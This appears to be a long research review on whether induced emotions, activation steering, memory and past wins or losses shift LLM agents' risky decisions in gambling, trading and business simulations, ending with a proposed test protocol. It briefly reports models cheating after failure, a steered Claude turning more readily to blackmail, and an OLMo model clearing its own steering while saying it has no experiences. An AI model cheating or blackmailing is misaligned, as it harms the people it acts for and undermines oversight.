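The direction of the effect also fits poorly with a simple comparison to mood. In the human experiments, people in a bad mood generally accepted fewer gambles. If cheating counts as a risk, Gemma took more risks after failing, which would look more like a gambler trying to recover losses.

A direct test would be to give a model seven rejections or seven neutral replies on a puzzle and then offer it the sealed and plain crates, with the odds stated. The model learns nothing about the crates from failing at a puzzle, so a consistent difference in purchases would be hard to explain as learning. There may well be no difference, because Gemma's frustrated tone almost disappeared after one question about a refrigerator and its error correction was no worse after rejection. But its questionnaire answers stayed more negative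 after that question, so the experiment is worth running.

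## Do induced or reported feelings change what models choose?

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inducing an emotion in a language model before the Iowa Gambling Task changes how it plays, and found no consistent effect. In other experiments, directly altering a model's activations did change its choices, sometimes without changing what the model wrote.

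### An angry story before a card game

The game has four decks and lasts 100 rounds. Decks A and B pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that they lose money in the long run. Decks C and D pay only $50 a card, but their penalties are small enough that they make a profit. Penalties are frequent in A and C, and rarer but larger in B and D. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and has to learn how the decks work from the results. The score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B.

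Before playing, each model wrote a story of about 100 words that would make it angry, without naming the emotion. In one, a friend loses a job unfairly. Ho and colleagues then put the story into the conversation as the model's answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" They also tried happiness, sadness and anxiety, but focused on anger because it gave strong and consistent ratings.

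The study tested four small models (GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) as three kinds of agent. The Query agent reads a list of its past results, the ReAct agent writes brief reasoning before each choice, and the Reflexion agent keeps a short memory of lessons. Each of the 12 model-agent combinations played 18 games with the angry story and 18 without it.

Ho and colleagues compared angry and neutral games on four measures for each combination. Only two of the 48 differences were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Both came from the ReAct agent on Qwen3-4B. In angry games, it drew about one more bad card in the first 20 rounds and also earned less.

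But testing each combination separately could hide a small shared effect. Anger lowered profit in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average change across all 12 was a drop of about 6% of the starting loan. The average score over 40 rounds fell by about two points, or one card. This is only a hint, because the combinations used the same payoff schedules and so weren't independent.

The study was also less sensitive for Reflexion agents, which are the most like an agent that saves lessons over a long run. It could reliably detect a shift of one or two cards in 20 for most Query and ReAct agents, but the shift had to be three or four cards for Reflexion agents. The most precise comparison, for the ReAct agent on Qwen2.5, was the least useful because without the story that agent drew exactly as many good cards as bad ones in every game and apparently learned nothing that anger could disturb.

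Ho and colleagues found no general pattern, so they looked for effects under particular conditions. When the Reflexion agent on GPT-oss-20b had a poor first 20 rounds, it improved less over the next 20 if it was angry. They interpret this as a weaker response to penalties. Anger also made the Query agents on both Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds, and the one on Qwen2.5 settled into repeating a choice about 11 rounds earlier. The Query agent on GPT-oss-20b settled later when angry. These changes in exploration didn't reliably lead to worse choices afterwards, and Ho and colleagues searched so many combinations that some of these effects may be due to chance.

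The null result counts against the idea that any angry text in an agent's context will badly distort its gambling, but it is much weaker evidence about mood. The story had nothing to do with the game and stayed the same as wins and losses accumulated, whereas in models of human mood, mood changes with every surprise. Raters checked the induction by judging only the emotion in the stories, so the language models may no longer have been representing anger by round 30.

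The score doesn't isolate risk-taking either. In the classic version of the game, A and B have the same average loss, and C and D have the same average gain. A player who wanted more risk could move from A to B, or from C to D, without changing the score.

Induced emotion can matter more when the model knows the odds. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced fear often made models extremely risk-averse, and Qwen3-8B almost never gambled. The models may only have been playing a frightened character, but an agent that did this with real money would still turn down good bets.

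### How a gain would feel and whether to gamble for it

Without inducing any emotion, Marks and Vollberg asked ten models to rate how gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and had them choose between gambles and sure amounts in the same range.

When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, most of them rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash was the most extreme. Its ratings for an amount of x pounds roughly followed these curves:

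Gain: 37.7 × x^0.15

Loss: −13.4 × x^0.35

Suppose Gemini is offered an even chance of winning £1 or losing £4. These curves predict a feeling of +37.7 for the win and −21.8 for the loss, so the gamble should feel good on balance. But the gamble loses £1.50 on average, and Gemini took at most 10% of the gambles that were worse than the sure amount. In its choices, Gemini weighted losses about 1.04 times as heavily as gains. This ratio ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models with chat training, compared with about 2 in people.

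Most models were risk-averse, choosing a gamble over a sure amount with the same expected value only 11% to 38% of the time.

The ratings also depended heavily on what else was in the model's context. Kimi K2.5 rated a £10 gain about 1.6 times as highly as a £1 gain when it rated each outcome alone, 3.6 times when the context included its earlier ratings, and 9.1 times when it rated all the outcomes in one prompt. Including earlier ratings removed the gap between gains and losses for Kimi, but GPT-5 nano still rated a £1 gain above a £1 loss. In a stock-trading version, the gap disappeared for both models. The happiness ratings from older GPT models may depend on earlier ratings in the same way.

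To test whether the ratings explained choices, Marks and Vollberg fitted one set of equations based on each run's feeling ratings and another based on money. They compared the two sets using BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better account. In the fairest test, a model chooses with its own earlier ratings in view. For GPT-5 nano, money explained the choices far better, scoring 650 against 1,534 for feelings. For Kimi, feelings scored 985, better than the 1,393 for the best money equation fitted to all runs together. But a money equation fitted separately to each run scored 819, so Kimi's ratings may only have reflected differences between runs in how it valued money.

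Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that the models hold one set of values for feelings and another for choices. A choice always lets a model compare outcomes, and when the models could also do this while giving ratings, the ratings lost most of their tilt towards gains. The ratings were also about imagined outcomes, so the experiment can't show what a model does after actually winning or losing.

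### Steering emotion in a planning agent

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Qwen3-8B along three dimensions: valence (pleasantness), arousal (excitement) and dominance (sense of control). They set each dimension between −10 and +10 while leaving the task and prompt unchanged. They also built an agent that makes a plan, decides whether to revise it and then carries it out.

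With valence set to a mildly negative −3, the agent produced 33% more workable plans than in the neutral state, and in a separate safety test the model's rate of harmful, biased or invented output fell by 53%. At +6, the agent revised its plans 23% less often. If a winning streak produced a similar state, an agent might stick to a plan that had stopped working. But Sun and colleagues imposed these states and left emotions that develop during a task to future work.

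Performance on many measures was best near the middle of the scale and worse at both ends. Strong steering in almost any direction can disrupt a network, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of emotion. But when randomly chosen features were steered instead, accuracy on a logic test varied 71% less, which suggests that the emotion features matter. Still, choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain over the neutral setting.

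Different negative states can also have different effects. Mildly negative valence made Qwen's answers safer, whereas steering Claude towards desperation made it more likely to use blackmail.

### A hidden preference for one of two places

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), a model "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. During the visits to one zone, Berg and Kaiser steered the model with a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant passages. They then turned steering off, since steering that is still active when a model decides can directly influence its answer, and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

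Models tended to choose a zone where they had received positive steering and avoid one where they had received negative steering. But the steering had also changed their descriptions, so they could have been reacting to their own words.

In a second version, the model wrote every description without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it reread the finished text, steering it only during the passages about one zone. The text was identical in every condition, and only the cached results of reading it differed. In five of seven models, the choice still shifted with the strength and sign of the steering. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised the odds of choosing the zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

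This result shows that a model can store a good or bad association with an option and act on it later. Some people in Eldar and Niv's experiment did something similar when they overrated slot machines they had played in a good mood. The cache differed only because the experimenters had interfered with it, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary agents carry a mood hidden from their text. In an agent, a record of losses might change the activations while the model reads about a new supplier and make that supplier less attractive, but nobody has yet tested this with real wins and losses.

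Unrealistically strong steering probably isn't the whole explanation. Berg and Kaiser still detected an effect at one thirty-second of the full dose in the three models they tested at lower strengths. For OLMo, that dose is about 1% of the typical activation size. This is smaller than the natural rise in Qwen's task-badness reading before it cheated, though the comparison is between different models and different directions.

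The stored preference also behaves more like an opinion of the place than a mood, which in a person would tend to affect choices about unrelated things. When the descriptions were about visits by someone called Maya, steering the model during her visits affected its own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. This steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

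Most of the effect seems to come from training after the base version. The effect was small in the base version of OLMo and grew mainly during preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The direction barely changed between versions, so the model apparently learned to act on a distinction it could already represent.

Berg and Kaiser's zones had no payoffs, so these choices can't show a change in risk-taking. The crate test suggested earlier for Gemma could measure such a change if steering during the zone visits replaced the rejections.

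### When reports, activations and choices disagree

OLMo's actions could also contradict its words. Berg and Kaiser gave it a tool that cleared any steering from its next reply. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with about 7% under steering in random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. In one of these turns, it called the tool while also writing that as an AI it had no personal experiences. The test covered only one model and doesn't separate the effect of the activations from that of any change in the text.

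A model's ratings can also fail to match its activations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes of their activations. Over ten turns, the happiness probe fell on average while the happiness rating rose. Even where a probe and its rating were clearly related, the probe reading before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 14% for the reading just after it.

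Asking a model for a rating shifted the probe's reading a lot, and asking about the length of its last reply shifted it just as much. The ratings still carried some information, since steering a model along a probe's direction usually changed its rating. But a rating may mostly describe the model's state after being asked.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models' ratings of their own general character traits predicted their behaviour inconsistently. For several traits, higher ratings went with less of the matching behaviour.

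So evidence for the second link, from a carried state to a choice, must come from what agents choose. An agent that has lost money all week might say everything is fine and still avoid the sealed crate, or complain at length and keep buying it.

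## Trading agents that carry their history from day to day

Trading agents make risky choices for weeks at a time, and their records show every position they take. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated accounts at live market prices for a month. Each of five models had one account with persistent memory and a matched account without it.

### A month of trading with and without memory

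Each account started with $10,000 on April 13, 2026, and could trade six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US stocks. Every four hours the agent began a new round, in which it checked prices and news and could place orders. Cash and positions carried over in both accounts. The agent with memory could also save rules, each stating a condition, what had happened under it and what to do next time. When it searched its memory, the software ranked the rules by this score, where d is a rule's age in days:

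score = 0.8 × similarity to the current situation + 0.2 × 0.5^(d/7)

The last term halves every week, a little like the way an outcome's effect on mood fades, but it counts for only a fifth of the score. A 30-day-old rule still outranks a new one if its similarity is about 0.24 higher, so the agent can keep retrieving an early lesson all month.

Zhao and colleagues used two measures of bad outcomes. *Maximum drawdown* is an account's largest fall from an earlier high. If an account rises to $10,500, falls to $9,975 and then recovers, its maximum drawdown is 525/10,500, or 5%, even if it ends the month with a profit. *Tail loss* is the average loss over the worst 5% of time intervals. The paper defines these intervals as hourly, so they would be the worst 36 hours of the month. But the results fit longer intervals better, because Grok's tail loss without memory was 1.10% even though only five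 of its intervals lost more than 1%.

| Model | Return, without → with memory | Maximum drawdown | Tail loss | Rules stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3.45% → +1.99% | 1.41% → 1.51% | 0.41% → 0.28% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% → +1.78% | 2.70% → 0.13% | 0.45% → 0.05% | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.46% → +2.14% | 2.42% → 2.36% | 0.66% → 0.61% | 93 |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07% → +0.84% | 4.31% → 1.01% | 1.10% → 0.27% | 12 |
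| Qwen3-Max | +6.83% → +0.33% | 2.84% → 1.33% | 0.70% → 0.32% | 11 |

Tail loss was smaller with memory in all five models, and maximum drawdown in four. Returns rose in two models and fell in three.

### Useful learning or just caution?

An agent can reduce both its return and its tail loss (its losses in the worst intervals) without learning anything about markets, by investing less. If it halves every position, both roughly halve. The three models that made money without memory seem to have done no better than this when given memory. Their returns fell by a larger proportion than their tail losses, so none of them earned more for the risk it took. With memory, GPT-5.4 had 68% of its former tail loss but only 58% of its former return. The figures were 92% and 62% for Gemini, and 46% and 5% for Qwen.

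DeepSeek and Grok went from a loss to a profit, which they couldn't have done just by taking smaller versions of the same positions. They may have learned something useful or just been luckier.

Most of the saved rules that Zhao and colleagues describe favor caution. DeepSeek retrieved a rule to wait for higher trading volume and left $9,330 in cash, while the matched account held cryptocurrencies that then did badly. Grok followed a rule to keep its Bitcoin position small near a price ceiling, which also helped. Qwen had rules about waiting out small losses and trimming winners, and it missed a rally in the cryptocurrency Solana that the matched account bought into. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one rule, against buying Bitcoin or Ether near a recent high. That rule continues to apply as prices change because the recent high moves with them.

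For most models, the reduction in tail loss from memory was about the same from April 23 onward as over the whole month. It should have been larger in the later period if caution built up as rules accumulated. The reduction for DeepSeek was 0.44 percentage points in the later period and 0.40 over the whole month, and the figures for GPT-5.4, Grok and Qwen also barely changed. Gemini, which stored by far the most rules, was the exception, at 0.15 in the later period and 0.05 over the whole month. The comparison is not very sensitive, because the later period makes up two-thirds of the month, but it gives little support to the idea that the agents became steadily more cautious.

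The agents may also have saved cautious rules because of their instructions. The basic prompt tells them that their performance will be measured by drawdowns, sharp losses and extreme losses, and that they should reduce risk after two losses in a row.

More importantly, the experiment compared agents that could save rules with agents that couldn't, rather than lucky agents with unlucky ones. Even the agents that couldn't save rules could look up their recent decisions and profits. Each model also had only one account in each condition. Gemini's account with memory fell about 1.8 percentage points behind the matched account in the first ten days, while the memory was still filling up. That gap was larger than the one at the end of the month, so chance alone might produce differences as large as the final one.

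### Six months of agents in production

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, drawn from two fleets that their own lab built. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the second, which ran from June to August, roughly 100 agents at a time traded contracts that follow the price of an asset, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000. Users of both fleets set five sliders, including one for risk tolerance, and could write a strategy in plain language.

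In the second fleet, *leverage* (the size of a position relative to the money put up for it) depended most on how the user had set up the agent. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425, so going from the lowest setting to the highest added 1.7. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. The interface also influenced what agents bought. They saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

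Barton and colleagues conclude that settings and interface limits matter more than strategy text. That's broadly fair, but the text also affected how agents traded. When users named a leverage in their strategy, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely (correlation of 0.84). In the second fleet, written instructions also often overrode the trading-frequency slider.

The paper mentions behaviour after wins and losses only in passing, reporting that recent profit and loss did not have an effect on position sizes comparable to that of the settings. It gives no estimate. A very large effect on leverage is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The remark doesn't cover whether agents traded less often or chose different assets after losing.

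The 60% figure also does not rule out lasting effects of luck. Suppose two agents have identical settings, but one loses money in its first week and uses low leverage from then on. Over three months, the analysis would count the resulting gap in leverage mostly as a stable difference between the agents.

The agents' median leverage also stayed at 5 across a nearly sixfold range in the asset's volatility over the previous day. If agents don't adjust leverage to something as relevant as volatility, it would be a little surprising if they adjusted it much to their own past wins and losses.

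Their memory did carry old material forward, though. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had been deleted from its settings, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. A new agent with the same settings would have traded differently, so this is path dependence, but it didn't come from good or bad luck. Agents that wrote to memory more often also tended to make less money (a correlation of −0.20). Barton and colleagues call memory a contamination channel, and saved lessons can mislead. But the causation could run the other way, if agents that are losing money have more to write about.

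### Selling winners and keeping losers

The best evidence that an agent's own trading history affects its next trade comes from a simulated market. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had 14 mostly older models trade one stock for 20 rounds, carrying notes from each round to the next. The stock paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 14 (0.7/0.05). The agents' instructions included this value.

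Ouyang and Sui tested for the *disposition effect*, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. They compared the latest price with each agent's average purchase price, treating the four shares it started with as bought at 14. An agent that then buys two shares at 20 has an average of (4 × 14 + 2 × 20)/6, or 16, while one that buys two at 11 has an average of 13. At a price of 15, the first agent has a loss on paper and the second has a gain, although both hold six shares of the same stock.

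Agents with a gain were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers. Part of this could reflect their expectations, since an agent should sell if it thinks the price will fall. After controlling for the agents' own price forecasts, the effect was still 3.3 points. (These figures also adjust for differences between agents, rounds and simulations. Adjusting only for differences between agents, the effect dropped from 5.0 points to 1.6.)

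These agents' choices depended on the purchase price, which looks quite unlike an effect of mood. Mood would fade and would also affect choices about other assets, whereas a purchase price stays the same and concerns only one asset. In the human experiments, a good mood also generally made people take more risk, but these agents tended to sell the risky asset when they were ahead and keep it when they were behind. Walsh and Barkett's models likewise bet more when they had a large loss that was still open.

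However, this measure is hard to interpret because an agent that never bought more shares has a gain exactly when the price is above 14, which is also what a share is worth. Selling at that point is sensible. The forecasts don't fully rule out this explanation, because an agent may expect an overpriced stock to stay overpriced and still prefer to take the money. A cleaner test would compare agents in the same round of the same market, where everyone faces the same price and only the purchase prices differ.

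The agents' forecasts also depended on past price changes. A 10% rise in the latest round raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 4.4 percentage points, and a rise three rounds earlier lowered it by about 0.8. This fading influence resembles a decay factor, but it applies to the market's price history, which was the same for every agent regardless of its own wins and losses.

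### Responses to losses and to reports of losses

Some agents respond to losses because their prompts include instructions for how to do so. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of trading in five US stocks with 32 agents per model. Each agent traded on either price patterns or company accounts and could switch between the two every ten trading days. Half the agents had a loss-averse personality written into their long-term memory.

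Li and colleagues scored each agent on how far returns had fallen in the periods after which it kept the same style. In all four models tested, loss-averse agents scored higher than agents without that trait. With GPT-4o-mini, a randomly chosen loss-averse agent outscored one without the trait 84% of the time. When the researchers removed all the personality prompts and split the agents at random, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

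A sentence in memory can therefore shape an agent's reaction to losses throughout a simulated year, but this result doesn't show that losses made any agent loss-averse. The score also counts any fall in returns as a setback, even if the agent still made money, as when its return drops from 5% in one period to 3% in the next.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) changed what agents read about their past instead of how they should feel about it. In the main experiment, five models made 52 weekly decisions about Bitcoin, Ether and the S&P 500 stock index. A separate risk layer cut back or blocked positions that broke its limits. Some agents received true reports of these interventions, rejected orders and trading costs. Others received placebo reports, with the same headings but invented values, or no reports. In a further test, agents whose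 trading was going well received false reports of severe problems.

Xue reports that both placebo and false reports could make agents too conservative. True reports helped some models match their plans to the risk limits and improved returns for others, but in some cases agents given placebo reports or no reports earned more in the short run.

This comes closer to a matched history than the memory experiment does, because the market stays the same while the reported past changes. It shows that a bad record can make an agent cautious even if the events in it never happened. That caution isn't necessarily bias, since an agent with no reason to doubt a report of repeated violations should be more careful. The case for bias is stronger when the agent's own portfolio plainly contradicts the report, as it did in the test with false reports of severe problems.

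### Setbacks in a simulated business

Business simulations offer little direct evidence of mood, though they might seem a better match for the shop with the two crates. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a vending machine business. Every model had runs that failed badly, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Typically the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then got sidetracked or abandoned the business.

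Behaviour changed after these setbacks, but a false belief explains the change better than a run of bad luck does. An agent with a false belief that its shelves are full will make strange decisions whether its recent results were good or bad. The breakdowns also weren't directly related to the context window being full, so a simple build-up of history isn't a good explanation either.

### Why field records are hard to interpret

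In a trading record, agents can appear to take more risk after winning even if winning has no effect on them. Suppose a bold agent always keeps 80% of its money in the market and a cautious one always keeps 20%. If the market rises by 5%, the bold agent gains 4% and the cautious one gains 1%, so the agent that won more is also taking more risk the next week. If the market had fallen by 5% instead, the agent that lost more would be taking more risk, which would look like loss-chasing. Neither agent changes its behaviour in either case. The agents' own habits helped produce their wins and losses, which were not assigned at random.

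Comparing each agent with its own past behaviour removes this error, but other things change along with an agent's results. Large losses often come in turbulent markets, where smaller positions are justified. Balances change too, so an agent that does nothing after a loss can seem to have raised its stake, as in the slot-machine experiments.

Agents also disappear from the data. Barton and colleagues counted between 500 and 599 agents over the life of the second fleet, but only 91 to 117 were active at once. If users tend to shut down agents that become reckless after losing, losses will seem to increase risk-taking less than they do among the agents that remain. Counting only closed positions leaves a similar gap, because it omits losing positions that an agent still holds.

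A large fleet provides less information than its size suggests because agents trading on the same day face the same market. A thousand losses on one bad day are closer to one event than to a thousand separate ones. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. After checking which days each group of agents had traded on, they withdrew two claims about which groups made money.

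Starting the same trading setup 15 minutes earlier or later also changed its results, by $55 to $109 in three comparisons. Gemini's two accounts in Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended $132 apart. Each started with $10,000, as did most of this fleet's accounts.

The models' choices are also noisy. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded situations three times each and did not let the models stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its trade in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. Because the history was the same in each replay, an agent that buys after a win and sells after a loss may well have done the reverse on another run.

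## How to measure history-driven drift in an agent

The protocol proposed below gives lucky and unlucky copies of an agent the same evidence, the same money and the same risky choice, which none of the experiments described so far did. Parts of it come from published studies, but the protocol as a whole is untested, and the agent and its results are invented.

The agent buys flour for a bakery, ordering each Monday from one of two mills. The steady mill always delivers, and the bakery makes $200 that week. The cheap mill delivers on time in 80% of weeks, and the bakery then makes $300. In the other weeks the flour comes late and the bakery loses $200. The cheap mill's expected value is 0.8 × $300 − 0.2 × $200 = $200, the same as the steady mill's. An on-time delivery from the cheap mill produces a reward prediction error of +$100, and a late one produces an error of −$400.

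### Building the histories

Every copy of the agent starts with a ten-week record of orders from the cheap mill. In the simplest design, two of the ten deliveries came late, so the total profit is 8 × $300 − 2 × $200, or $2,000, the same as the steady mill would have earned. One copy's record has the late deliveries in weeks 1 and 2, and another's has them in weeks 9 and 10. If deliveries are independent and the mill's reliability is stable, this difference in timing doesn't affect the chance of a late delivery in week 11.

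Another useful copy would have its late deliveries in weeks 7 and 8 instead of weeks 1 and 2. The models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested reacted to the latest outcome and hardly at all to earlier ones. An agent like that would treat the two histories the same, because the last delivery was on time in both. An agent with a slowly fading mood would be more cautious when the late deliveries were more recent.

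Histories can also differ in luck. Suppose all ten of the lucky copy's deliveries arrived on time, but four of the unlucky copy's ten came late. To keep the evidence equal, the researcher adds the mill's deliveries to other customers to both logs. In the lucky copy's log, 1,590 of these 1,990 deliveries were on time, and in the unlucky copy's, 1,594 were. Both logs then show 1,600 on-time deliveries out of 2,000, which supports an estimate of 80%. Each log should also state that the mill treats all customers alike, since otherwise the unlucky copy could reasonably suspect that the mill serves this bakery last.

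The order of outcomes becomes evidence as soon as the mill might have changed. Suppose the agent starts with a 2% suspicion that, two weeks ago, the mill's reliability dropped to 40%. If the last two deliveries were late, the probability of a drop rises to

0.02 × 0.6² / (0.02 × 0.6² + 0.98 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.155

The expected reliability falls to about 74%, which makes the cheap mill worth about $169, or $31 less than the steady one. If the last two deliveries were on time, the suspicion falls to 0.5% and the cheap mill is still worth about $199. So an agent that leaves the cheap mill after two recent failures may have good reason to. The experimenter therefore has to state in the log that failures are independent, as Nakayashiki did in half of the logs, and that nothing at the mill has changed.

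The researcher scripts the whole ten-week record, including the agent's side of it, and so can assign luck at random, which is impossible with field records. The script should present the orders as the agent's own decisions, because at least one early Claude model learned differently when choices were attributed to someone else.

### Fixing the balance and copying the agent

The lucky copy has earned $3,000 in ten weeks and the unlucky one $1,000, so the owner adds or removes money until every copy starts week 11 with $5,000. Neither copy should have a yearly profit target, because the unlucky one would be further from it and might have a good reason to gamble.

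Asking an agent about risk adds the question and the answer to its context, where they can affect later orders. To avoid this, the researcher copies the agent just before week 11, asks the copy one question and then deletes the copy. The original never sees the question. The researcher has to duplicate the notes file as well as the conversation, because a copy that shared the original's file could save its answer there, and the original would read it.

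Each copy should answer only one question because earlier questions can change later answers. In the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, the value Claude Opus 5 placed on a gamble shifted by about 15% of the gamble's expected value depending on whether the model saw all the sure alternatives together or one at a time.

Copying also lets researchers track how an effect fades. Suppose the originals order only from the steady mill for five weeks after the ten-week record, so they get no new surprises. With a decay factor of 0.8, about a third of the earlier surprises' influence should remain, but a bias that comes from a saved lesson might not fade at all.

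### What the copies read

All copies see the current prices, the official 80% reliability and the balance. They differ in what they can read about the past. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of copies that order from the cheap mill:

| Material about the past | After good luck | After bad luck | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Raw log | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
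| Raw log and an irrelevant note | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Raw log and the agent's own lesson | 56% | 44% | 12 points |

With no material about the past, lucky and unlucky copies read the same text, so any consistent gap between them means that something has leaked through, such as a balance that nobody reset. Reading about the outcomes in the raw log adds 4 points. The irrelevant note checks whether an extra item in memory has an effect by itself. Comparing the lesson with the irrelevant note gives an effect of 12 − 4, or 8 points, for the lesson. Nakayashiki used the same difference-in-differences.

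A lesson gives advice, but it usually also repeats the late deliveries. Nakayashiki points out that the tool experiment couldn't separate the two. Another group of copies could read the log with a note that repeats the late deliveries but gives no advice.

The test has to compare gaps, because any history, lucky or not, can change an agent's choices. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models attempted the same tasks with a past dialogue and with a fresh start. They succeeded only with the fresh start in 34 cases, and only with the dialogue in 5. If a bakery agent with a log ordered from the cheap mill less often than one without, the cause could be the extra text.

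Content can matter much more than length, though. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) gave models different histories followed by the same final question. One model answered 41 of 46 questions correctly from a fresh start and 42 after a neutral exchange, but only 16 after the full earlier conversation. The neutral exchange helps rule out having any prior conversation as the cause of the drop.

### The fitted model

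A regression can combine all these choices into one estimate of the bias:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ΔEV + b₂E + cH

The left side is the *log-odds* of choosing the cheap mill. It is zero when the probability p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The terms on the right, with money in hundreds of dollars, are:

- a is the agent's general leaning towards the cheap mill.
- ΔEV is the cheap mill's expected value minus the steady mill's, at this week's prices and the official reliability.
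- E is the correction to that difference that the evidence in the log justifies.
- H is the decayed sum of past prediction errors, as in the happiness equation, with decay factor γ.

*Sparks of Rationality* fits a similar curve to choices between a lottery and a sure amount, using the difference in value between the two options and a fixed leaning toward one of them. The terms E and H add the effect of the agent's past.

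An agent that treats evidence and prices consistently should have equal b₁ and b₂, because a one-dollar drop in expected profit should have the same effect whether it comes from a price rise or from a justified loss of confidence in the mill. To estimate b₂, some copies need logs with truly different reliability. For example, if only 1,500 of 2,000 deliveries were on time, the cheap mill is worth $175 and E is −0.25. These copies also reveal whether an agent ignores its record altogether.

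If c is zero, past surprises affect risk-taking only through the evidence they provide. If c is positive, good surprises make the agent take more risk and bad ones make it take less, as the human mood models predict. If c is negative, the effect is reversed, which could be an attempt to win back losses or protect gains.

For the three histories with two late deliveries, and γ = 0.8, the model gives these shares of orders from the cheap mill (assuming a, ΔEV and E are zero):

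| Late deliveries | H | c = 0.05 | c = 0 | c = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | +2.95 | 54% | 50% | 46% |
| Weeks 7 and 8 | −1.30 | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Weeks 9 and 10 | −4.54 | 44% | 50% | 56% |

The ratio of c to b₁ converts the bias into money, which is more useful to an owner than a coefficient. Suppose b₁ is 2, so that a $10 increase in the cheap mill's expected profit raises the log-odds by 0.2. If c is 0.05, each $100 of decayed surprise has the same effect as $2.50 of expected profit. H differs by 7.49 between the copy with the earliest failures and the copy with the latest, so the cheap mill's expected profit would have to be about $19 a week higher for the late-failure copy to choose it as often as the early-failure copy does.

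Errors in the estimate of E lead to errors in the estimate of c. Suppose the agent has no bias but has the 2% suspicion described above. It should value the cheap mill $30 less after the latest failures than after the earliest ones, which lowers its log-odds by 0.60. A researcher who left this out of E would estimate c at 0.60/7.49, or about 0.08, which is larger than the real bias in the table. With matched histories and a clear statement that nothing has changed, E is the same for all copies and can't be mistaken for H.

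The researcher also needs to estimate the decay factor γ, since there is no good reason to assume that agents share the human value. If γ is zero, only the last delivery matters. The researcher can fit the model at several values of γ and see which predicts new choices best. This doesn't work if c is close to zero, because γ then hardly affects the predictions.

### How many decisions the test needs

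Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The manual for Stata's *power twoproportions*, a command in a statistics program, has a standard formula for two independent groups. With equal groups it becomes:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The result is about 1,570 decisions per arm, or 3,140 in total. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take only about 390 per arm.

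Asking 1,570 copies with the same history would meet the sample size the formula requires, but the result would mostly reflect that one history. The researcher needs many scenarios with different names, prices and sequences of deliveries. Copies from the same scenario tend to choose alike, so they provide less information than independent ones. If each scenario has ten copies and their choices have a correlation of 0.1, an unpaired comparison needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many decisions, or nearly 3,000 per arm.

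Treating related answers as independent can be a serious error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, handles the problem by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers.

Pairing can bring the required sample size back down. The researcher runs the lucky and unlucky histories in the same scenario and compares the two choices. Only pairs in which the choices differ show which history leads to more risk. By the approximation in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), detecting a five-point shift takes about 3,140 × d pairs, where d is the share of pairs that differ. That is about 1,570 pairs if half differ, as with two independent coin flips, and about 314 if the model is steadier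 and only a tenth differ.

Comparing two memory arms takes more decisions. Detecting a five-point difference between their gaps, without pairing, requires about 3,140 decisions in each of four groups, or more than 12,000 in total. This is still affordable for short tasks. Nakayashiki's 90,106 requests for a choice of tool cost $298, about a third of a cent each. Each decision would cost far more if the agent had to reread months of conversation to make it.

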